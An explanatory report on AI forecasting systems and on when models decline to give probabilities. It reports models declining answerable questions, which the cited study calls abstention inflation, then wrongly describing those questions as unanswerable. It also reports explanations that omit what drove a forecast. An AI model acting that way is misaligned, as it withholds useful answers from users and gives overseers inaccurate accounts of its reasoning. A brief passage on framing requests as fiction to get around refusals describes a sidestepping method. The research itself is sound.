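OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec lists ways to limit the harm from a model's mistakes, including "expressing uncertainty" and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. A model that answers "It is difficult to predict" expresses uncertainty but doesn't give users that information. A model that gives a probability with its reasons does both, though under the Spec's default it would state the probability in words unless someone asked for a percentage.

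A model may decline to give a probability because the business whose product it runs in has told it to. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, and those from a developer, meaning a company that builds a product on the model, outrank those from the product's users. If a shipping line tells its assistant not to discuss labour disputes, the assistant should generally follow that instruction even when a charity using it asks for the odds of a strike. That refusal would not show whether the model could have estimated the odds.

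Under the Spec, however, a model that lacks the ability to carry out one instruction should say so and then attempt the rest. In the dock dispute, that suggests a model with no web access should say that it can't check for a vote and still estimate the chance of a strike. The Spec describes what OpenAI intends, but the company acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully match it.

### Does declining reflect a lack of knowledge?

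If models declined only when they lacked an answer, giving them an extra way to decline would hardly lower their accuracy. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,000 logic problems. Each problem gave some facts and a conclusion, which the model had to judge true or false. The researchers then added "Unknown" as a third option, although every problem had a definite answer. The current version of the study uses three models from 2026.

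| Model | Accuracy without "Unknown" | Accuracy with "Unknown" | Chose "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.7% | 64.2% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 73.1% | 47.6% | 45.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 82.3% | 66.7% | 27.0% |

Adding "Unknown" as an answer option lowered the three models' accuracy by an average of 19.8 percentage points, and they chose it an average of 34.5% of the time. Ling and colleagues call this "abstention inflation". Adding "Unknown" had little effect on exam questions with four possible answers.

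When the researchers removed the "Unknown" option again, the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems they had declined. Guessing would get 50%, so models that knew only 32% of the answers and guessed the rest would reach 66% (0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.66). When "Unknown" was available, about 91% of the answers the models gave were correct. The models were therefore mostly declining the harder problems, and their choices reflected what they knew to some degree. Whether they declined too often depends on how serious an error would be. If models were meant to answer only when they were at least 75% confident, they would be right to decline a problem with a 66% chance of success.

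Other results fit less well with the idea that models decline for good reasons. When Ling and colleagues replaced the option "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose it nearly as often as "Unknown". One model wrote, "I'll go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty." The researchers conclude that the extra option itself triggers the behaviour. The quotation also suggests a milder reading, that an unsure model picks any option that lets it avoid committing to an answer.

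When models were asked whether they had declined because they could not solve a problem or because it was objectively unanswerable, they said it was unanswerable at least 94.6% of the time. That explanation was wrong, because all of the problems had answers. In about 41% of the cases where a model declined, a separate program judged that the model's written reasoning had already reached the correct answer. A model's statement that "nobody can know" whether the dock workers will strike may be an equally unreliable description of the evidence.

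Ling and colleagues trace part of the problem to instruction tuning, which trains a model to respond to requests. In the smaller versions of Google's Gemma 4, the instruction-tuned models chose "Unknown" more often than the versions without this training. In the two largest, this difference mostly disappeared. They suggest that training examples don't clearly separate questions that have no answer from questions the model can't solve, because the model gets the same reward for declining either kind. Forecasts add a third situation, in which the outcome is uncertain but the model has good evidence about its probability.

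Logic problems cannot test that third situation, because a model that fully understands a logic problem should be certain of the answer. It may fully understand the dock dispute and still give a probability of 60%. If it declines whenever its probability is close to 50%, it will decline to forecast the 20 disputes with a vote, where its forecasts are most useful.

To test whether an assistant declines to forecast because it lacks knowledge, a tester would therefore need two sets of replies to the same resolvable questions. The first would show which questions the assistant declines in ordinary use, and the second would give a probability for every question, including the declined ones. Once the outcomes were known, the tester could check whether the probabilities for the declined questions were more accurate than the base rate. If they were, as they would be in the 20 disputes with a vote,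 the assistant had withheld useful forecasts; otherwise, it had little to offer on those questions.

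## How do forecasting systems produce a probability where a plain chatbot might decline?

A chatbot without web access can't find out in December whether the dock workers' union has held a strike vote, which gives it some reason to decline. A forecasting system can look up the vote because it pairs a language model with software that searches the news. The software also runs the model on the question several times and combines the answers into one probability. The system doesn't let the model decline, either. The prompt in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) includes the instruction "You have to come up with the best guess".

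### From a question to a probability

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, built around GPT-4, which later systems still resemble. It would handle the dock question roughly as follows.

1. The model splits the question into smaller ones, such as whether the members have voted, when the contract runs out and how far apart the two sides are on pay.
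2. It writes a search query for each of these, plus some for the original question. The software sends them to news services and accepts only articles published before the date of the forecast.
3. A cheaper model reads the title and first 250 words of each article and rates its relevance. A story about airport staff would probably drop out here, while a local report of the strike vote would stay.
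4. The cheaper model summarises the articles that remain, and the forecasting model receives the 15 most relevant summaries.
5. The forecasting model restates the question, argues why the workers might strike and why they might not, weighs the arguments and makes a first estimate.
6. It checks that estimate for overconfidence and against the base rate. If alarming coverage of the vote led it to say 75%, the record of 12 strikes in 20 such disputes should bring it back towards 60%.
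7. The system collects six forecasts, three from GPT-4 with different prompts and three from a version of GPT-4 with extra training, and combines them.

For the extra training, Halawi and colleagues generated 73,632 forecasts with written reasoning on old questions. They kept the 13,253 that beat the human crowd's forecast and stayed within 15 percentage points of it, then trained GPT-4 on the most recent 6,000. They set the limit to avoid teaching overconfidence, since an overly extreme forecast can also beat the crowd if it happens to come true.

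They tested the system on 914 questions that opened after the models' training data ended, then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed.

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.179 |
| Without the extra training | 0.186 |
| Without the extra training or the news search | 0.206 |
| GPT-4 with a single simple prompt | 0.208 |
| Human crowd | 0.149 |

News made the largest difference. Without it, the carefully chosen reasoning prompts did hardly better than a simple one.

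Halawi and colleagues also let the system decline. It answered only when the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the question was still fairly new and the search had found at least five relevant articles. On the 22% of forecasts that met all three conditions, the system scored 0.240 and the crowd 0.247 (lower is better). These questions were hard, so the system's score was worse than its overall 0.179, but it did best relative to the crowd on them. The number of articles was a poor guide to when to decline. Requiring at least five articles alone improved the system's score only from 0.179 to 0.175, and the crowd's score improved by more.

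### How much depends on the search

Some early studies found that search did not help. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, attribute this partly to crude searching. Their system, built at a research group of the investment firm Bridgewater, chooses each query after reading the results of the last one. If a first search mentioned a planned ballot, the next could look for the result. On ForecastBench questions, with individual runs averaged and no further correction, this step-by-step search scored 0.114 (lower is better), compared with 0.117 for a fixed set of three queries to the same search service and 0.123 for no search.

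The difference was far larger in a live test in August 2025. On 64 prediction-market questions that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. The sample is small, and recent news probably matters more for questions about to close than for most others. Still, a model that has to give a number without current information can do considerably worse than always saying 50%, so a chatbot without news or a base rate may be right to abstain.

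When a forecasting system can see market prices, weaknesses in its search can be hard to detect. Alur and colleagues tested their system on the ForecastBench questions drawn from prediction platforms, both with and without the current market price.

| | Without the price | With the price |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Step-by-step search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The market price alone scored 0.096, so a model that saw the price but could not search would have scored better by copying it. The charity is unlikely to find a prediction market on a strike at its own port, so the first column is the better guide to what it can expect.

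A model that finds the right article must also change its forecast enough. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2026) tested small open models on 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item, and compared their forecast changes with those of the Metaculus community. The models' forecasts tended to move too little. After reading about the strike vote, for example, such a model might raise its forecast from 20% to 30% when the record supports 60%. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for leading ones. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that makes updating an explicit step. It keeps a current probability and a summary of the evidence, and revises both as it searches. It had the best overall score among the outside systems he compared on 400 past ForecastBench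 questions.

### Combining several forecasts

A model can give different answers to the same question, because its output is partly random and one run may miss an article that another finds. The simplest remedy is to average the runs. For n forecasts p₁ to pₙ with mean m, and an outcome o of 1 or 0,

average of (pᵢ − o)² = (m − o)² + average of (pᵢ − m)²

The term on the left is the expected Brier score of a run picked at random, and (m − o)² is the score of the mean. The last term is the spread of the runs, which is never negative, so the mean can't do worse than the expected score of a random run. Suppose one run gives the strike 40% and another 80%. If the workers strike, the two runs score 0.36 and 0.04, an average of 0.20, while their mean of 60% scores 0.16. If they don't, the runs average 0.40 and the mean scores 0.36, so the mean is better by 0.04 in both cases.

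Halawi and colleagues used a trimmed mean, which usually drops the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging the rest. If six runs gave 45%, 55%, 60%, 60%, 65% and 95%, the plain mean would be about 63% and the trimmed mean 60%. Alur and colleagues found that such methods performed about equally well. On ForecastBench, a single run of their system scored 0.118, while the mean, median and trimmed mean of ten runs all scored about 0.114. Most of the improvement came from the first five runs or so.

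Averaging can't supply a fact that every run missed, so if no run finds the vote, the mean will stay near 20% however many runs there are. When some runs find it and others don't, another search is more useful than an average. Alur and colleagues therefore added a supervisor, a model that reads the ten lines of reasoning, identifies where they disagree and searches for evidence to settle the matter. Its forecast replaces the mean only if it has high confidence in the change. This improved the score to 0.1125. A supervisor that read the same forecasts but could not search scored 0.117, worse than the plain mean, and its reasoning suggested to the researchers that it gave too much weight to outliers.

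### Recalibrating the result

Alur and colleagues found that their models hedged, giving 60% when the evidence supported 85%. They suspect training on human ratings, which may reward caution. Prompts that told the models to be bolder did little, so they corrected the final number with a formula known as Platt scaling. In the simple form they used, the corrected probability q comes from the original p by

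ln(q / (1 − q)) = d × ln(p / (1 − p))

where p/(1 − p) is the odds of the event. With d above 1, the formula pushes every forecast away from 50%. They set d to √3, about 1.73, a value from earlier theoretical work, to avoid tuning it to their own test. A forecast of 60% has odds of 1.5. Raising 1.5 to the power 1.73 gives odds of about 2.02, or 67%. In the same way, 30% becomes 19% and 10% becomes 2%. The correction improved their score from 0.114 to 0.108.

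This last step can change the charity's decision, because the charity reroutes above 25% and the formula lowers any forecast between 25% and about 35% to below that threshold. The correction improves the forecasts if the system really does hedge, but makes them worse if they were already calibrated. The forecaster who says 60% after a vote and 10% without one would instead say 67% and 2%, and its Brier score over the 100 disputes would worsen from 0.120 to 0.126.

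Whether to recalibrate depends on the system. Metaculus found that Platt scaling would have improved bots' Brier scores on yes/no questions by 0.016 in the first half of 2025. Halawi and colleagues tried other standard corrections and saw no benefit, because their combined forecasts were already well calibrated.

Platt scaling adjusts every 30% forecast the same way, whatever the question. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to read both the question and another model's forecast, then correct the forecast. It learns from outcomes and from how closely human forecasters agreed. It also gives a range around the corrected figure, and the width of that range predicted errors better than the original model's stated confidence did. A system with this addition could tell the charity "30%, but this figure is shaky", which is more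 useful than a bare 30% or "I don't know".

### The 2026 systems and what their makers report

Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, describe how two leading entries on ForecastBench worked at the start of 2026. The entry from the company Cassi resembles the 2024 design. It writes sub-questions and search queries, retrieves current articles, and filters them for relevance and recency. It then collects forecasts from more than one model (o3 and GPT-5 at the time), and another model analyses their reasoning and chooses a final probability. If that probability is far from the market price, a model reviews it and may adjust it, a step that improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01. Cassi does not recalibrate the forecasts because it found that current models are already broadly calibrated. In July 2026 ForecastBench reported that Cassi's system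 was the top-ranked AI entry and that its architecture was much the same, with refinements to how it gathers and organises information.

The other entry, from xAI, was much simpler. xAI gave a preview version of Grok 4.20 the question and its usual search and programming tools, then averaged eight of its forecasts. The entry was level with Cassi's at the time. A newer model can do by itself much of what Halawi and colleagues had to build around GPT-4, such as deciding what to search for next.

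Metaculus's tournaments show a larger benefit from the surrounding software, which developers call scaffolding. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which use one prompt with different models. The best of them came 2nd out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th that autumn and 18th in spring 2026. In autumn 2025, the five best bots with scaffolding beat comparable simple bots by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question. Simple bots were gaining about 0.9 points a month from better models, so Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding is worth about nine months of model progress. Metaculus attributes its simple bots' fall in the rankings to nearly everyone now using a frontier model, which leaves scaffolding as the main difference between bots.

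Metaculus also asks bot makers how their bots work and correlates the answers with the bots' scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that a feature and the score rise together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they are unrelated. Two of the autumn correlations cover only prize winners.

| Feature | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More research sources | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Calculating base rates explicitly | 0.38 (winners only) | 0.02 |
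| Capping forecasts, for example at 3% and 97% | 0.48 (winners only) | −0.03 |

Two of the three correlations found in autumn had disappeared by spring. In the spring survey, using GPT-5.4 to make the final forecast had the strongest correlation with higher scores, at 0.42, followed by checking similar questions or markets, at 0.34, and extracting text directly from web pages, at 0.33. Exaggerating forecasts by formula, as Platt scaling does when d is above 1, correlated with lower scores, at −0.30. Metaculus tested 33 features, enough for one or two to look significant by chance, and none was significant after it corrected for this. Responding was also voluntary, and the makers of only 48 of the 180 scored bots did so.

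The surveys also can't separate the effect of a feature from the effect of the kind of developer who adds it. Combining several forecasts had a correlation of −0.19 in spring, although 86% of the autumn winners did it. That correlation is weak evidence against averaging compared with Alur and colleagues' experiment, which tested one run against ten runs of the same system on the same questions.

### Training on resolved questions

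Scaffolding leaves the model itself unchanged, but developers can also train a model on questions whose outcomes are known. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) gave a 14-billion-parameter model a question and some news headlines. The model reasoned and stated a probability, and its reward was the negative of the Brier score, which is 0 for a perfect forecast and −1 for complete certainty in the wrong answer. Training makes the model more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that led to higher rewards. The Brier score is proper, which means that the expected reward is highest when the model gives the probability its evidence supports.

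Turtel and colleagues also gave −1 to replies without a probability. If the evidence supports a 20% chance of a strike, a reply of 20% scores −0.16 on average, a reply of 50% scores −0.25, and a reply without a probability scores −1. Training under this rule very effectively stops the model from declining, even when it has no relevant information, because a reply of 50% always scores higher than declining. In the final evaluation, they gave replies without a probability −0.25, the same as a reply of 50%.

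Forecasting systems tend to give a number partly because of the score developers assign to declining. If that score were zero, the model would learn to decline every question it was not certain about. The reward doesn't teach a model when it should decline, but it does discourage answering 50% by default, since the base rate usually earns a higher score.

Open-ended questions need a different rule because the model has to name an answer and give a probability p that it is right. The prompt in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* sets the score at −(1 − p)² for a right answer and −1 − p² for a wrong one. If the model reports its true confidence c, its expected score is c² − 1. With a 60% chance of being right, that is −0.64. With a 3% chance, as when naming the day a strike will begin, it is −0.999, close to the minimum of −1 for an honest model. The rule rewards choosing the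 most likely answer but gives almost no benefit for a wild guess.

A proper reward can still produce overconfident forecasts if the training method distorts it. A common method, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and compares each reward with the group's average. The standard version also divides by the spread of the rewards. Suppose a strike has a 10% chance, and the model forecasts 0% in one attempt and 10% in another. The 0% forecast earns 0.01 more if there is no strike and 0.19 less if there is one, so it does worse on average. Dividing by the spread makes the two differences the same size, so the 0% forecast does better on average because there is no strike nine times out of ten. In Turtel and colleagues' experiments, 39% of forecasts from the standard method were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 8% when the division was left out. Their best system, which used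 another method without the division and combined seven runs, improved the Brier score from 0.215 to 0.190 on 1,265 questions. That was better than OpenAI's much larger o1, at 0.202, but worse than market prices, at 0.151.

The scoring rule used in training also affects the forecasts. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), the model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score and discrimination, while the one trained on the log score was the best calibrated.

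Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air to search as well as forecast. It practised on 1,028 resolved events, forecasting most of them as of several dates, using only the news available on each date. The test used 230 later events, many with more than two possible outcomes. Training improved the model's Brier score (original formula, lower is better) from 0.731 to 0.626, about level with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771. The outcome the model rated most likely was correct 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6% before training.

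To find out where the gain came from, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the trained and untrained versions had each found and had several models forecast from them. The trained version's articles improved every model's score, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. When both versions used the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better, so most of the gain came from turning evidence into better probabilities. With no articles, the untrained model scored 0.801, slightly worse than a forecast that treats all outcomes as equally likely, though the difference could be due to chance.

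### What a model's internal activity adds

The probability a model states may not be the best one that can be obtained from it. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (July 2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for forecasting. It gives a short answer to each question and states its confidence that the answer is right. They trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, to predict whether the answer would turn out to be correct.

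When the model's stated confidence was 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and at 75% it was right 44% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9.3 percentage points for stated confidence and 4.4 for the probe. The probe was also better calibrated in two general-purpose models without special forecasting training. In GLM-4.7-Flash, the gap was 28.7 points for stated confidence and 5.4 for the probe, and in GLM-4.5-Air it was 25.5 and 10.2.

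This does not quite show that the forecasting model had information missing from its stated confidence. The probe separated right answers from wrong ones no better than the stated confidence did, and it had the advantage of training on thousands of outcomes. Platt scaling fitted to the same outcomes might have closed much of the gap. In the researchers' mathematics experiment, recalibrated stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than the probe in one of two models. The evidence is stronger for GLM-4.5-Air, where the probe also separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. Either way, a developer who can read a model's internal activity could show users the probe's figure, but users can't get it themselves through a chat window.

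The study also gives the charity a reason to be careful with a model's explanations. When removing one news article changed the forecast by more than five percentage points, the written reasoning did not change correspondingly in 23% of cases. The charity might therefore check every reason the model gives and still miss an article that changed the forecast. When the researchers inserted a fabricated article, the model adopted its claims on more than four fifths of the questions, so a false report of a strike vote could move the forecast as much as a true one. The model did, however, nearly always cite the fabricated article.

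### How later information leaks into tests

Most of these results come from backtests, in which a system forecasts past events as if from an earlier date. Backtests are quick because nobody has to wait for the outcome, but they are valid only if the system has no information from after that date.

Some leaks come from the model's training text. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) describes how this happens when the training cutoff is later than the date of the supposed forecast. The text need not contain the question or its answer. A model asked about the dock strike as of December has a strong hint if it has read February articles about empty shelves. Telling the model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, a study cited in Metaculus's review of the field, found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to pretend not to know.

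Search is another source of leakage. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) found substantial leakage from both ordinary prompting and unfiltered search. Date filters help but are not reliable, because websites update old pages and search engines misdate them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020. One result had the wrong date. Another was an article about how the Electoral College works, which relates to "jan 6" only because of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Even a correctly dated article can leak information if the search engine ranks it highly because of later events.

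The choice of questions can also give away answers. Someone who writes test questions from March's newspapers will tend to ask about ports in the news, and a port is more likely to be in the news if its workers went on strike. A system that detected it was being backtested could raise its forecast of a strike for that reason alone.

Researchers can limit the effect of leakage. Turtel and colleagues used only test questions dated after the last training question had resolved, excluded questions not yet due to close, and had o3 flag news that should not have been available. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of their search results contained later information. When they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with five or more suspect results, the Brier score rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1166, so leakage probably explains little of their system's performance.

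Live questions prevent leaks because their outcomes don't exist yet. Karger and colleagues' ForecastBench uses only questions with no known answer when the forecasts come in. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describe a system called FutureWorld that uses live questions for training: a model researches open questions and receives its reward once they resolve. But live questions take time to resolve. ForecastBench waits 50 days after a model's first forecasts before ranking it. Alur and colleagues counted the results of their live test after less than two weeks, when only 64 questions had resolved. That was too few to tell whether their system, which scored 0.100, was really more accurate than the market prices, which scored 0.111.

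## How accurate are models' probabilities today, and where do they fail?

The best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that settle within a few months, according to contests that had more questions than Alur and colleagues' live test and so give a clearer answer. There is less evidence about calibration, which matters to the charity because it compares the stated probability directly with its 25% threshold. There is also little evidence about questions that begin with "if", distant events and the progress of AI, which forecasters have repeatedly underestimated.

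### Bots against professionals

Metaculus has compared bots with professional forecasters since 2024, in a series now called FutureEval. It chooses the professionals for their record on its site and the clarity of their explanations. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of those questions, which Metaculus picked more or less at random. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had only the last hour and a half. Neither group could see the other's forecasts.

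Metaculus chose a team of ten bots by their scores on questions the professionals did not answer, so that luck on the shared questions could not affect the selection. On yes/no questions, it took the median of each team's probabilities. The head-to-head score is then 100 × ln(b/h), where b is the probability the bots gave to what happened and h is the probability the professionals gave. A negative average means the professionals were more accurate. The last column of the table converts each average into the probability the bots would have given to an outcome that the professionals put at 60%.

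| Season | Bots' head-to-head score | Bots' probability when the professionals gave 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

In the second quarter of 2025, every professional beat every bot. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that only four of the ten did so by summer 2026. The summer gap of 0.26 points between the two teams is no evidence that the professionals were better, because equally accurate teams would finish at least that far apart about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). It does not prove that the teams were equal either. The 95% confidence interval for the spring score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which is consistent with a real lead of nearly five points.

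The fall in the bots' scores up to mid-2025 does not mean models were getting worse. In 2025 Metaculus added multiple-choice and numeric questions, on which the bots scored −32.9 and −23.2 in the second quarter, compared with −14.8 on yes/no questions. The professionals also told Metaculus they had learned to work as a team. By spring 2026 the bots scored −2.5 on yes/no questions and led by 3.5 on numeric ones, though there were only 27 numeric questions.

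A team of selected bots achieved the near-tie. In spring the best single bot scored −4.5, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. A charity that relied on one leading system should therefore expect slightly worse forecasts than those scored in the bottom rows of the table.

### The Metaculus Cup

People and bots compete in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions. In the spring 2026 Cup, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In the summer Cup, an AI won for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), and another AI system came second, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

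Luck can have a large effect on results from only fifty questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) compares such results to exhibition matches, even though he works with Preseen and has an interest in its success. He attributes the bots' progress largely to how much research they can do. Preseen's bot read election results in Amharic for one Cup question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. In the dock dispute, a similar bot might find a strike vote announced only in the union's bulletin. De Neufville still sees bots misapply probability, show overconfidence in their reasoning and miss connections that other forecasters make.

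### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

Each ForecastBench round has 500 questions, half generated from datasets and half taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, ForecastBench announced that AI systems had "likely" reached parity with superforecasters. Cassi's system came closest to the superforecasters' accuracy. If it were as accurate as they are, it would still trail them by at least the observed margin 41% of the time by chance. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, that figure was 14% to 16%.

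AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. According to ForecastBench, market questions test judgement better in some ways, because many concern one-off events that can't be forecast just by looking up a long series of data. In August, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, with a Brier Index of 76.6 against 75.6. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* casts doubt on how much the two kinds of question differ. ForecastBench's examples of market questions include whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which climate data can largely answer.

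The 39 superforecasters also answered only once, in July 2024, and ForecastBench warns that its statistical link between them and current systems becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment adds that they worked mostly alone and updated little, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts in teams. That objection is fair, but ForecastBench uses the median of their forecasts, which already cancels out many individual errors, and Metaculus's professionals did discuss their questions and still finished level with the bots. ForecastBench has announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment would prefer a continuing contest on questions proposed by real decision-makers, with both sides able to update their forecasts.

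Scores published on different dates may not be comparable. The superforecasters' Brier Index on market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months of 2026, although their forecasts had not changed. Dominus attributes the fall to the way ForecastBench rescales scores as its pool of questions gets harder.

### Has anyone beaten the market price?

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price alongside each market question, so they may be able to score well by doing little more than repeating it. Dominus compared 527 entries with the market and found that 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each result would have been significant if tested alone (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus thinks it is fair to judge them that way because other people had singled out both before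 the analysis.

The test scored forecasts against the price on the day they were due, although Dominus describes the standard as the price each forecaster was shown. The due-date price was ten days newer and slightly more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084. Some entries may therefore have improved on the price they saw but failed to beat the newer one.

Simpler models get most of their accuracy from the market price. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models with and without the price. A typical one had a Brier Index of 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, so these models usually lost accuracy when they departed from it.

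Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. According to its explanation of one forecast, the system relied heavily on market trackers. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% probability, while the market's probability was in the low 90s and the AI system's was at first below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, and Good Judgment counts this as a success for human judgement, but a single outcome cannot show that 100% was better calibrated than 92%.

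The charity probably has no market price to copy, but search can at least partly make up for this. Alur and colleagues' system scored better than the market price without being given it, although its searches may have found the price or commentary based on it.

### Accuracy without calibration

All these contests measure accuracy, but a forecaster can be accurate without being calibrated. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to every dispute that will end in a strike and 30% to the rest. Its Brier score is 0.3² = 0.09, which is better than the 0.12 of the forecaster who looks up the vote. But both numbers are above the charity's threshold, so the charity reroutes every time.

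| Forecaster | Brier score | Miscalibration | Charity's loss per dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 70% before every strike and 30% otherwise | 0.09 | 0.09 | 25 |
| Looks up the vote, says 60% or 10% | 0.12 | 0 | 13 |
| Declines (charity uses the base rate) | None | None | 20 |

The charity does worse with the more accurate forecaster than with no forecast. If it knew that forecaster's record, it could treat 30% as "no strike" and 70% as "strike", and lose only 5.

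The near-tie with professionals puts some limit on how badly calibrated the leading bots can be. Imagine that they said 30% whenever the professionals, with the same information, correctly said 20%. The bots would lose, on average,

100 × [0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.7)] ≈ 2.6 points

That is ten times the summer gap. But a deficit of 2.6 points is well within spring's confidence interval, so it could go undetected in a contest of this size. The bots might also have made up for poor calibration with better information.

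Checking calibration directly requires far more forecasts than the spring comparison's 63 yes/no questions, which were spread across all levels of probability. To measure how often events given about 30% happen, within five percentage points and with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05² ≈ 320 forecasts near 30%. Metaculus's spring analysis and ForecastBench's July announcement report accuracy but no calibration curves.

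Direct measurements from 2026, such as those by Sarfati and colleagues, cover smaller models. The evidence for leading systems is indirect. Cassi's developers see no need to recalibrate its forecasts. Platt scaling would have helped Metaculus's bots in early 2025, but by spring 2026 it was associated with lower scores. This is weak evidence that leading systems hedge less than they used to.

Researchers have tested human crowds on a much larger scale. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. An AI system that relies on market prices could reproduce both the calibration and the bias.

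### What an ordinary chatbot gives

A person who asks a chatbot about the dock strike is using a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that these models are about six months behind the specialised systems that win forecasting contests. How long the model reasons also matters. Metaculus ran eight pairs of simple bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned, and the one that reasoned more scored higher in every pair. GPT-5.1's average peer score was 11.3 with more reasoning and 4.6 with the standard amount. A quick reply from a chatbot may therefore be noticeably less accurate than a slow one from the same model.

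*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 models on Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024, giving them news summaries and a simple prompt. Brier scores ranged from 0.135 for o3 to 0.274 for GPT-4o-mini, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. Expert forecasters were significantly more accurate than the best models. The models generally did worse on economics than on politics. Lu suggests that this is partly because economic questions often split a figure such as inflation into ranges, and language models tend to handle numbers less well.

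DeepSeek's two models left nine questions about relations between China and Taiwan unanswered, which Lu attributes to censorship in the company's official service.

Lu also asked models for forecasts as fiction, a common way to get around refusals. The models wrote a script in which two famous forecasters discuss the event on the day the question resolves. This worsened o3's score from 0.135 to 0.199, even though it had the same news. A user who gets around a refusal this way may receive a much poorer forecast than the model could have given directly.

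### Conditional and causal questions

A conditional question asks for a probability assuming that something else happens, as in "If the employer improves its offer, will the workers strike?" Companies such as FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer such forecasts. According to Alexander, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models in about 2025, the models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand the idea. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected steady improvement but thought models were still behind top superforecasters.

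Conditional forecasts are slow to test because nobody can grade one unless its condition comes true. If each condition has a 20% chance of coming true, a tester would need about 1,600 forecasts near 30% to get 320 that can be graded.

A causal question is about what difference an action would make. Even a perfectly calibrated conditional forecast can give the wrong answer to a causal question. Suppose the 100 past disputes also differed in how far apart the two sides were on pay. The table shows how many ended in a strike.

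| | Members had voted | No vote |
|---|---|---|
| Wide pay gap | 12 of 15 | 8 of 10 |
| Narrow pay gap | 0 of 5 | 0 of 70 |
| All disputes | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

Of the disputes with a wide pay gap, 80% ended in a strike whether or not the members had voted, and none of those with a narrow gap did. A vote predicts a strike only because unions tend to hold votes when the gap is wide. The charity can still rely on the 60%, because it only wants to know what will happen. But the same figures would mislead a mediator who wants to prevent the strike, because they make it look as though persuading the union to postpone its vote would help.

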